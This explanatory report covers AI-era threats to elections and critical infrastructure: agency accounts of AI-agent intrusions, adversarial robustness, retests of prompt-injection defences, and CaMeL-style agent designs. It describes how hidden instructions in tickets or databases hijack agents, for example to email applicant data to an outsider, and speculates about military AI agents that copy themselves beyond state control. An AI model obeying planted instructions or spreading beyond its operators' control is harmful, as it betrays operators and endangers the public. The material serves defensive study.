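Voters can't see inside a counting machine or a registration database, so they have no direct way to tell whether an attack failed. According to a US indictment, Iranian operatives circulated a video in October 2020 of what they claimed was a hacker creating fraudulent absentee ballots. They had stolen voter data from one state, but there was no sign that they had changed a vote. A convincing false claim may make people doubt an election nearly as much as a successful attack would.

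Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some attackers may welcome being exposed, because exposure makes people suspicious of genuine opinions too. They warn that, at the extreme, growing doubts about election authorities could make voters accept a postponed election or the rejection of certified results. Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. Alyukov and colleagues cite research linking alarm about disinformation to lower trust in the media and more support for repressive policies. They add that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets.

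Paper ballots let officials answer doubts about the count with evidence. Suppose a machine has counted a million ballots and reports that one of two candidates won by 20,000 votes. Each vote switched between them changes the margin by two, so switching votes could have reversed the result only if the machine misread at least 10,000 ballots, or 1%. Auditors draw 300 ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it. If 1% of the records are wrong, the chance that the sample contains none of them is:

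*0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%*

If the margin were only 2,000 votes, auditors would need to check about 3,000 ballots for the same assurance. In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials keep checking ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, and count every ballot by hand if it never is. The audit works whether a hacker, a software bug or a doctored mark caused the machine to miscount, because a person reads the paper ballots. It depends on officials keeping the ballots secure and on voters having checked any ballot a machine printed for them.

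People may reject an election result even when an audit provides good evidence for it. Georgia counted about five million presidential ballots by hand in 2020. The count confirmed the winner and found several thousand ballots that counties had missed, but many supporters of the losing candidate still believed the election was stolen.

Audits also cover only the ballots that officials accepted. They can't help a voter who missed the registration deadline because of a chatbot, or one whose ballot envelope was rejected over a signature. Those voters need a warning early enough to fix the problem. American law lets someone whose name is wrongly missing from the voter list cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside and count if they confirm that the person was entitled to vote.

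## Who is attacking infrastructure now, and is AI their target?

Criminals and state-backed groups broke into government agencies and infrastructure companies in several countries in autumn 2026, often using AI agents to carry out much of the attack. Most of the break-ins officials have described relied on ordinary weaknesses, such as guessable passwords and unpatched software. Attackers have targeted AI systems that guard money or hold valuable keys, but there appears to be no public record of an attack on an AI system disrupting power, water or transport.

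### What officials reported

Security agencies use the term *agentic offensive framework* for software in which AI agents carry out stages of a break-in. Developers made many of these programs for authorised security tests, and attackers have adopted them. Four agencies described such attacks between November 24 and December 5:

| Agency | What attackers reached | Disruption | What is not public |
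|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Footholds in some organisations' systems | Downtime on some internet-facing services | Number of incidents |
| Swiss National Cyber Security Centre | IT systems in four of five cases, including two infrastructure operators | No major outages | Victims, exact sectors, attackers |
| CISA (United States) | Not specified | None described | Number of incidents, victims, effects |
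| FBI (United States) | Not specified | None described | Victims, attackers |

None of the four reported damage to physical equipment. The Swiss agency's director said there had been no major outages. The American agencies did not mention any, which is weaker evidence that none occurred. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated November 30, mentions "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations but does not describe their effects. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches.

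The US departments of Defense, Treasury, Justice and Agriculture disclosed breaches around the same time, though officials haven't tied all of them to AI. Companies that help hacking victims told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. These figures suggest a real increase but don't show how much of it AI caused.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on December 5, covers campaigns against several infrastructure sectors since at least October. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order directed agencies to use the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

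The FBI had given more detail on November 13 in an alert about a tool called ARTEX, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Attackers had used ARTEX since August against organisations in finance, energy, health care and other sectors. They stole personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. After a compromise affecting customers of a cloud backup service, they also tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The alert doesn't establish how many of those attempts worked, or what attackers reached at any energy company.

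The UK cyber centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Three weeks before that report, British officials had warned that AI was uncovering far more software flaws, although experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. Both statements could be true, because attackers can use AI in more attacks without exploiting flaws as fast as others find them.

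Switzerland gave the most precise figures, but they changed within two days. On November 24, the Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* announced the country's first confirmed cases and described every known attack as successful. On November 26, the agency's director, Florian Schütz, counted five attacks, four of them successful. Three of the five targeted infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded, according to Constantin's (2026) *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. The agency hasn't explained the difference.

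Some coverage mentioned electricity, drinking water and telecoms, but *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that these are examples of what Switzerland counts as critical infrastructure, not the sectors that attackers hit. Four successes in five attacks also don't imply an 80% success rate, because a company is more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt, and some of the Swiss victims came forward voluntarily.

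### Attacks with AI, attacks on AI and neither

In the incidents behind these warnings, the attackers used AI. In another case, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents to do about 80% to 90% of the work of attacking around 30 organisations. Public accounts of these cases don't identify any victim's AI system as the target.

Most of the confirmed attacks on AI hit targets outside industrial control systems. The LiteLLM attackers compromised a supplier of AI software, and fraudsters in California and Shanghai fooled face-recognition systems used to protect public money. Other attackers want to copy the AI itself. AFCEA, an American association for defence communications, describes a CISA advisory about campaigns to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT through distillation. This copying harms the models' makers, but it doesn't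 disrupt equipment or mislead the people operating it.

Some of the most visible disruption that autumn belongs in neither group. In mid-November, Microsoft 365 suffered a widespread outage, American aviation regulators halted flights nationwide for hours, and several large banks had problems. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence had emerged linking the outages to ARTEX. Skinner reported that by December officials had attributed most of them to technical faults. In the same period, hackers used a flaw in Optimizely, a tool for improving websites, to put malicious code on the sites of at least 178 organisations. Stanton doesn't connect this attack to AI.

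In its December notice, the FBI warns that outsiders can hide instructions in emails, invoices or customer tickets to trick a company's AI tools into unauthorised actions, much as the attacker of the invented water utility did. The warning is part of the FBI's advice to companies and doesn't cite a case, so it isn't evidence that anyone has attacked an infrastructure operator this way.

### Why ordinary flaws are often enough

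Schütz said AI agents "cannot get into a system" unless it has a flaw. The Swiss agency has found agents exploiting default or easily guessed passwords and known flaws in systems connected to the internet. CISA likewise thinks AI tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the vulnerabilities they target. The UK centre thinks good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

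There may be exceptions. According to Greig, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had apparently used one of these tools to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia. Even if that is correct, nothing in the account suggests the flaw was in an AI system.

Attackers have plenty of ordinary flaws to choose from. The French technology site Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has barely changed. But a steady share of a growing total is still a growing number:

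*flaws exploited = flaws recorded × share exploited*

Applying this share to 2026 gives about 1,400 exploited flaws. The total for 2025 was less than half as large, so the same share gives fewer than 700. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws recorded in October and November. Criminals with that many tested ways into ordinary software have little need to learn how to fool an AI model.

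*“Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients”* (2022) made a related argument before AI agents became capable hackers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared academic attacks on machine learning with what practitioners encounter. They argued that real attackers mostly use simpler tricks than computing gradients, the calculation that designers of adversarial stickers rely on. For example, fraudsters got fake web pages past a commercial detector by blurring or cropping company logos.

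Attackers who use simple methods still target AI. The fraudsters with the blurred logos were attacking an AI system, and so was the man who wore wigs to claim unemployment benefits in California. An operator that prepares only for sophisticated attacks on its models could miss tricks as simple as these.

### Why attackers' targets could change

Until recently, few plants gave AI much control. The assistant at the two gas plants has read-only access, and Yokogawa made learned control a standard function only in November 2026. The lack of known attacks on AI with control over plants may therefore reflect how few such systems there are, more than how well they resist attack. Criminals have already attacked AI that organisations trusted with identity checks or valuable access keys.

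Fixing ordinary flaws also wouldn't remove the risk. Schütz described AI agents as attackers, but prompt injection turns the victim's own AI agent against its operator. A water utility could patch every program it owns and still have an AI maintenance agent that acts on a false ticket. In May 2026, American, British and Australian agencies warned that every component of an AI agent gives attackers more to exploit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026).

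Investigators may also fail to recognise attacks on AI. S2i2's *When Software Starts Acting on Its Own*, a summary of official guidance, notes that a compromised agent can appear to work normally. A bad recommendation from such an agent could look like an ordinary mistake. By contrast, the UK centre considers today's AI hacking tools easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier.

This difference could distort the public record:

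*recorded attacks = actual attacks × chance that investigators recognise them*

Suppose attackers carry out 100 break-ins with AI tools and 20 attacks on AI systems. If investigators recognise 90% of the break-ins but only 5% of the attacks on AI, they will record 90 break-ins and one attack on AI. AI would seem to be a target in about 1% of cases, when the true share is 17%.

These recognition rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument shows that attacks on AI could be undercounted, but not that many have happened, since any record could be missing some attacks. Investigators could look for missed attacks by re-examining unexplained errors at companies that use AI agents and checking what the agents had read beforehand.

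The argument about ordinary flaws describes 2026 better, while the reply to it is more persuasive about the next few years. The two are also compatible. As plants give AI more authority, an attacker who wants to misuse the AI will probably begin with a stolen password or a compromised supplier, because those methods already work.

### What the attackers want

Many attackers want money. The FBI said the attacks on South Korean financial institutions were financially motivated, and the ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace was meant to force a payment. Extortion works only if the victim knows something is wrong, so locking a company's computers is usually more useful to a criminal than quietly corrupting a forecast. An AI system would still be a good target for ransom if the company couldn't operate without it.

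Greig reports that Microsoft has seen evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups use a tool called ARTEX, and that Google has observed another tool, Cairn, in intrusions at American aerospace companies. A company's AI assistant could be attractive to spies, who prefer to go unnoticed, because it may have access to documents from many departments and its searches would look routine.

Some states break into networks now so they can cause damage later, in a crisis or war. Security agencies call this *pre-positioning*. According to The Record, Britain's cyber agency warned in 2026 that Russian military intelligence was compromising home and small-office routers to intercept passwords and map networks for further targeting. Outsiders often can't tell pre-positioning from espionage, because the same access can serve both.

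Computer Weekly reported that the UK centre managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it between January and May 2026. That figure covers all kinds of incidents, so it doesn't show how many involved AI or which motive was most common. The centre's head, Richard Horne, expects that in wartime attackers will exploit the flaws organisations tolerate now.

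On December 29, 2025, saboteurs struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national team that investigated, concluded that their only aim was destruction. The attackers damaged control equipment at the farms and cut their communications with the grid operator, but the farms kept producing electricity. The attack on the heating plant failed to interrupt its supply.

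Investigators linked the attack in Poland to Russia but disagreed about which group was responsible. The attackers exploited poorly protected internet-facing devices and default passwords. CERT Polska suspected that one of the programs used to erase data was written with the help of a language model. None of the reported targets was an AI system.

Non-state groups commit sabotage too. In December 2025, a joint international advisory warned that pro-Russia hacktivists, or politically motivated hackers, were attacking critical infrastructure, according to Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025).

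### Could a military AI agent cause a catastrophe?

As far as anyone knows, people directed the attack in Poland. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will eventually build AI agents that plan and carry out such operations by themselves. They acknowledge there is no public evidence that a fully autonomous agent of this kind is in use.

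Dubber and Lazar expect AI cyberattack agents to target electricity, fuel and water, because the threat of mass disruption gives a state power over its rivals. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys a government or cuts it off from its networks. This might appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. They fear that competition will push states to deploy agents before testing them properly. If a state then lost control of an agent that had copied itself across many networks, defenders would have to find and remove every copy.

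Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- *The agents would be too fragile.* They reply that computer networks follow well-specified rules and are easier for software to interpret than the physical world. Two self-spreading programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without being able to adapt.
- *Defenders would notice large models being copied.* They point to past breaches in which intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection.
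- *States could agree to ban them.* They doubt that anyone could verify a ban, since a state that reveals the flaws its weapons exploit makes those weapons useless.

A dead-hand agent deters opponents only if they believe it exists, but proving that it does could help them find it and fix the flaws it relies on. A state might instead hint at the agent or give a limited demonstration, though opponents would then have trouble telling a real weapon from a bluff.

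Several experts interviewed for Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, apparently in 2025, were less worried. John Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that even very large cyberattacks usually cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that NotPetya, potentially the costliest in history, caused about $10 billion in damage. He also thought there was "a very high capability bar" for attacking the most important infrastructure. Security expert Bruce Schneier said AI had produced mediocre results when told to break into a network. In the long run, he expected AI to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix the flaws it finds.

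The claims about what AI can't do are outdated. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two models could complete simulated network intrusions from start to finish without human help. The Swiss cases show that attackers using AI agents can now get into the IT systems of real infrastructure operators.

But getting into a network is different from causing a blackout. In Poland, attackers reached the controls of dozens of sites, but the electricity stayed on. Dubber and Lazar identified the final stage of an attack, when the agent has to carry out its mission, as the weakest part of their case. Their point about orderly networks also applies better to moving between computers than to damaging a power plant, where an attacker has to understand the machinery and its safety systems.

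Halstead's historical argument also has a weakness, because past losses come from a period when a large attack needed many hours of skilled human work, and AI reduces that work. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told Transformer that there is no database for a technology without precedent, so people may feel safer than they are. Past losses are a reasonable guide to the cost of a typical attack, but they can't rule out a rare catastrophe of a new kind.

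In a narrower forecast, the UK centre considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Such an attack would not have to cause a blackout, and could instead lock a power company's billing computers. The centre also expects defenders to keep a structural advantage, because they can change the systems they control, provided they invest in doing so.

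## How much protection can robustness research give?

Robustness research makes some attacks on AI much harder and can rule out a few completely, but only within limits that researchers define in advance. Some researchers train models on worst-case inputs. Others prove that small changes to an input can't alter a model's answer, or design AI agents so that outside text can't determine their actions. These secure agent designs have held up best against attackers who adapt, but the agents complete fewer tasks.

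### Training on the worst case

In ordinary training, a developer adjusts a model's weights to reduce its average error on a set of examples. In adversarial training, the program first searches for the small change to each example that causes the largest error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits Madry and colleagues with expressing this as a minimum over a maximum:

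*min over θ of E[ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]*

Here *x* is an input such as a photo, *y* is its correct label and *θ* stands for the weights of the model *f*. The attacker's change is *δ*, *L* measures the model's error, and *E* is the average over all training examples. The largest change to any single value, *‖δ‖∞*, can't exceed *ε*. A common test sets *ε* at 8/255, so each colour value of a pixel can move by at most eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

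If the inner search takes ten steps, training requires roughly eleven times as much computation, because each example needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published up to 2024, with ordinary ones. The table shows three of the four tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of tiny photos in 10 and 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photos in 1,000.

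| Test | Largest change allowed | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Average robust model, unaltered images | Average robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 96.1% | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 91.0% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% under attack. On unaltered images, it made about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model. Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models have better designs. When Bunzel compared models of the same or a similar design, the average loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 12.0 percentage points to 7.6.

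Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose the best ordinary model misreads every altered image, and attackers alter a share *a* of all images. The two models make equally many mistakes when:

*(0.995 − 0.936) × (1 − a) = 0.753 × a, so a ≈ 7%*

The robust model makes fewer mistakes overall than the standard model only if attackers alter more than about 7% of its inputs, and hardly any road camera is attacked that often. But this comparison counts all mistakes equally, while an attacker would choose to cause the most harmful ones.

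Bigger models and more training data help up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which robustness on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. It also cites an experiment in which changing the colours of images but not their brightness cut a standard model's accuracy below 10%. Training against one kind of change doesn't necessarily protect against another.

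A sticker on a road sign changes a small area of the image completely, whereas the usual robustness training covers slight changes to the whole image. A carmaker could instead train its system on images of signs with stickers, but it would have to anticipate the stickers' sizes and positions.

### What a certificate covers

Adversarial training can't guarantee that a better search won't find an input change that fools the model. Early robustness claims often failed for this reason. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

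A certified defence instead proves that no change below a given size alters the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The best-known technique for large networks is *randomized smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and has the model label them all. The most common label wins. A small change to the original image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. The certified distance is:

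*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))*

- *R* is the radius within which the answer can't change. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, here on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).
- *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, which measures its strength.
- *pA* is the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *pB* is the probability of the runner-up.
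- *Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. For example, *Φ⁻¹*(0.9) is 1.28 because a normally distributed value has a 90% chance of falling below 1.28 standard deviations above the average.

With *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1:

*R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64*

In practice, the program estimates the two probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

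A radius of 0.64 is tiny for a photo. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a change of that size, spread evenly, moves each value by less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers only 1,200 values, but if it shifts each by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the size of the change is √(1,200 × 0.5²), or about 17.3, which is 27 times the certified radius. Certifying the image against this sticker with the same vote shares would require a *σ* of about 13.5, which is enough noise to make the picture unrecognisable.

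Researchers have built other certificates for stickers. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers different parts of an image in turn and checks whether the model's answers agree. If the sticker is small enough, at least one cover hides it completely. The method could guarantee a correct answer for 62% of ImageNet test images when a square patch covered no more than 2% of the pixels, wherever the patch was placed. This protects against a small sticker but not against a well-made fake stop sign, which the model would read correctly.

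Text has a similar problem. Changing "open" to "closed" in a maintenance note alters one word but reverses the note's meaning, so a good model should change its answer, and a certificate that the answer stays the same would be undesirable. No measure of distance separates true sentences from false ones, and an attacker can mislead a model that reads the text correctly by writing a fluent lie.

### Twelve defences retested

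Developers of language models therefore rely more on training and filtering than on proofs. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations retested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers (Nasr, Carlini et al., *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the retests showed that many were weak.

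The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that were not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues tailored each attack to the defence and ran it with plenty of computing power.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
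| Separate models that detect attacks | 4 | 71% against one, above 90% against the others |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

One of the trained models let through only 2% of the attacks in a standard benchmark but 96% of the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image models, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed. Searching for new attacks throughout training, as in the min-max formula, did help image models, but it protected them only against the kinds of change included in the search.

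The team also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. A lone attacker might do worse than the whole group. The 12 defences were tested on different benchmarks, so their rates can't be used to rank them.

Filters have continued to do badly in adaptive tests. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used an attacker that had six rounds to improve and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. Against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack in a fixed set but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. PIGuard and another filter also removed harmless text that the agents needed, so the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks.

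The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. PIGuard missed 17% of adaptive attacks when the request specified the action and all its details, but 54% when the request told the agent to do whatever a document said. A utility that tells its maintenance agent to "deal with today's tickets" is making the second kind of request.

The newest models resist much better without any filter, but their resistance depends on who is attacking. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues had teams of cooperating AI agents attack seven models in 100 scenarios (*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, November 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust, resisting in 87 scenarios when the attackers had 150 tries and in 66 when they had 320. Four other models, three of them Chinese, each resisted in only one scenario.

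The strongest attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, the same model they were attacking. Agents running on weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded within 150 tries. A defence that passes its tests today may therefore fail once attackers get a better model, even if the operator changes nothing. The attack success rates may overstate the danger in practice, because Google's additional safeguards were off and the attackers only had to trigger a harmless, unrelated action, which a model might resist less firmly than a harmful one.

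### Agents that plan before they read

The best-known design that keeps outside text from choosing an agent's actions is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle the water utility's tickets as follows:

1. An employee asks the agent to update the parts schedule from a supplier's latest ticket. A *privileged* model sees this request but never the ticket. It writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts the delivery date and enters it in the schedule.
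2. Ordinary software runs the program. To extract the date, it passes the ticket to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The software labels that value with its source and a list of who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, fixed rules check the labels and allow or block the action. For example, a rule could stop a date from an outside source from changing the schedule without approval.

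The planted passage about the standby pump reaches only the quarantined model, which at worst returns a false date. That model can't get the pump taken out of service, because the program contains no such step.

CaMeL's protection makes agents less useful. The original CaMeL paper reported that the system completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as much text, which makes the models more expensive to run.

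Other tests found larger losses in usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL, and the researchers had an interest in their own system doing better. Ma and colleagues, who also have a competing design, found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

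Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write a program for data it hasn't seen, so it needs to know the format of each tool's output. The team had to add these formats to the tool descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

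### Gaps between the agents

CaMeL protects one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each using CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the messaging agent email the applicants' details to an outsider.

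Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and software keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instruction channel. On a benchmark of fixed attacks, an average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered completion of the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. The team didn't test attacks that adapt to multi-CaMeL, so the zero success rate is weaker evidence of security than the argument that the design gives outside text no route to the instructions.

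Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model instead wrote a plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. This design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add steps to the plan, but could use a fake button or pop-up to make the agent take the wrong branch.

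Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check the whole plan before it runs. For instance, a company could require the incident team's approval before any plan disconnects a computer. If a plan could break the rule, the software shows the planning model how, and the model tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans.

Less restrictive designs keep more of an agent's usefulness. Progent checks each action against rules about which tools the agent may use and how, and developers can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding it. In three runs with a small open model, Narisetty and colleagues found that Progent cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they used only one template for this adaptive attack. The stronger attacker in *AutoDojo* succeeded 7.7% of the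 time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini.

Ordinary code can also protect secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against an adaptive attacker, and every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. A filter written in ordinary code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is better at catching a password, which has a known form, than a misleading recommendation.

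Overall, the evidence favours controls outside the model, though these have faced far fewer adaptive attacks than the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. They work best when an operator can say beforehand which actions a task requires.

### Laboratory assumptions and working plants

A defence that succeeds in a laboratory may be unusable in a power station. Thapa and colleagues identify five mismatches between research and infrastructure:

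| What research often assumes | What operators often have |
|---|---|
| Controlled experiments at a convenient pace | Attacks that move faster than staff can check and approve a response |
| Data and models that researchers can inspect | Suppliers' models with little information about their origin |
| One system with clear boundaries | Shared components and links to other systems |
| A person who can step in | Staff who must judge fast, unexplained recommendations |
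| Expert teams with mature tools | Skills and procedures that are still developing |

Old equipment, constant operation and short maintenance windows make all five obstacles harder to overcome. Adversarial training requires access to a model's weights, which a utility renting a model doesn't have, and a plant can't retrain and retest a controller every time a new attack appears. Randomized smoothing needs many runs of the model for each answer. If a certificate requires 100,000 runs at one millisecond each, computing it takes 100 seconds, which is too slow for a controller that must react within one second. CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent.

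False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose a utility's agent reads 2,000 messages a day, and a filter wrongly flags 1% of them. Staff must then check 20 harmless messages a day, or 7,300 a year. If one real attack arrives each year and the filter has a 90% chance of catching it, only about one alert in 8,000 is genuine. Staff who have seen thousands of false alarms may well dismiss the real one.

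Thapa and colleagues propose measuring the time from the start of an incident until staff have contained it, as well as a detector's speed and accuracy. They also want researchers to test combinations of attacks, such as poisoned data together with prompt injection and tampering with equipment. They reviewed published work, so they explain why defences may fail to reach plants but don't measure how often this happens.

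### What public programmes have produced

Governments have funded research on some of these problems. DARPA, the US defence research agency, started GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) around 2020. It aimed to explain why models are vulnerable, develop defences against broad classes of attack and test them realistically. Its published work includes Armory, a system for running repeatable tests, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photos of printed adversarial patches in public places. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, free software that began at IBM. These resources make it easier to expose weak defences, but GARD didn't produce a general solution to adversarial examples.

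A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), addresses the gap between laboratory tests and field conditions more directly. It aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions, using methods such as data poisoning, physical patches and electronic interference. Little about its findings appears to be public, so civilian operators can't yet learn much from them.

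Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that pursues mathematical guarantees for AI in settings such as energy networks. In the original plan, experts describe in mathematical terms how a system behaves and which outcomes are unacceptable. An AI then proposes a way to control the system, along with a proof that the risk stays below an agreed limit, and a separate program checks the proof. The programme's early publications dealt mainly with the theory and tools for writing such descriptions, which is still far from a demonstrated defence for a working grid. The proof also wouldn't cover an attack that the description leaves out, such as a way to falsify a sensor.

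### A robust model and a stolen password

Robustness concerns what a model does with its inputs, so it offers little protection when an attacker has valid credentials. The LiteLLM attackers stole keys and passwords without having to fool a model. Someone with a stolen cloud key can switch off a perfectly robust model, replace it or read its data.

Secure agent designs have the same limit. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted because it needs a trusted source for its plan. If an attacker signs in with an employee's password and asks the agent to take the standby pump out of service, the privileged model will plan to do it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that even an honest employee can undermine the design by pasting an outsider's text into a request. The software then labels that text as trusted, even if an attacker wrote it, and only a restriction on what the employee's agent may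 do can protect the pump.

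## How can operators limit the damage from a compromised AI system?

Operators can limit the damage by setting up a plant so that a mistaken or hijacked AI can't cause serious harm, however plausible its requests look. The most dependable protections are fixed limits, separate safety equipment and a simple controller that can take over from the AI. Requiring human approval offers less protection than it seems to. Manual operation has kept water flowing during several recent cyberattacks, but none of the published accounts describes a plant that had relied on AI.

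Measures to limit damage assume that some attacks will succeed. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, considers major disruptions to critical infrastructure inevitable (Geller, 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). The general approach is bounded deployment, and its main tools, according to Thapa and colleagues, are narrow permissions, isolation, controlled access to other software, human approval and a way to undo changes.

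### What nine agencies advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT). They advise operators to consider first whether an established tool would do the job, because AI adds complexity and often new connections that an attacker can use. Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because these models can invent plausible falsehoods.

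The agencies illustrate this assessment with a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, in order to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. If the AI is wrong, the company may replace parts too early, which it can afford. The example omits the opposite error, in which a faulty or hijacked model misses a failing generator.

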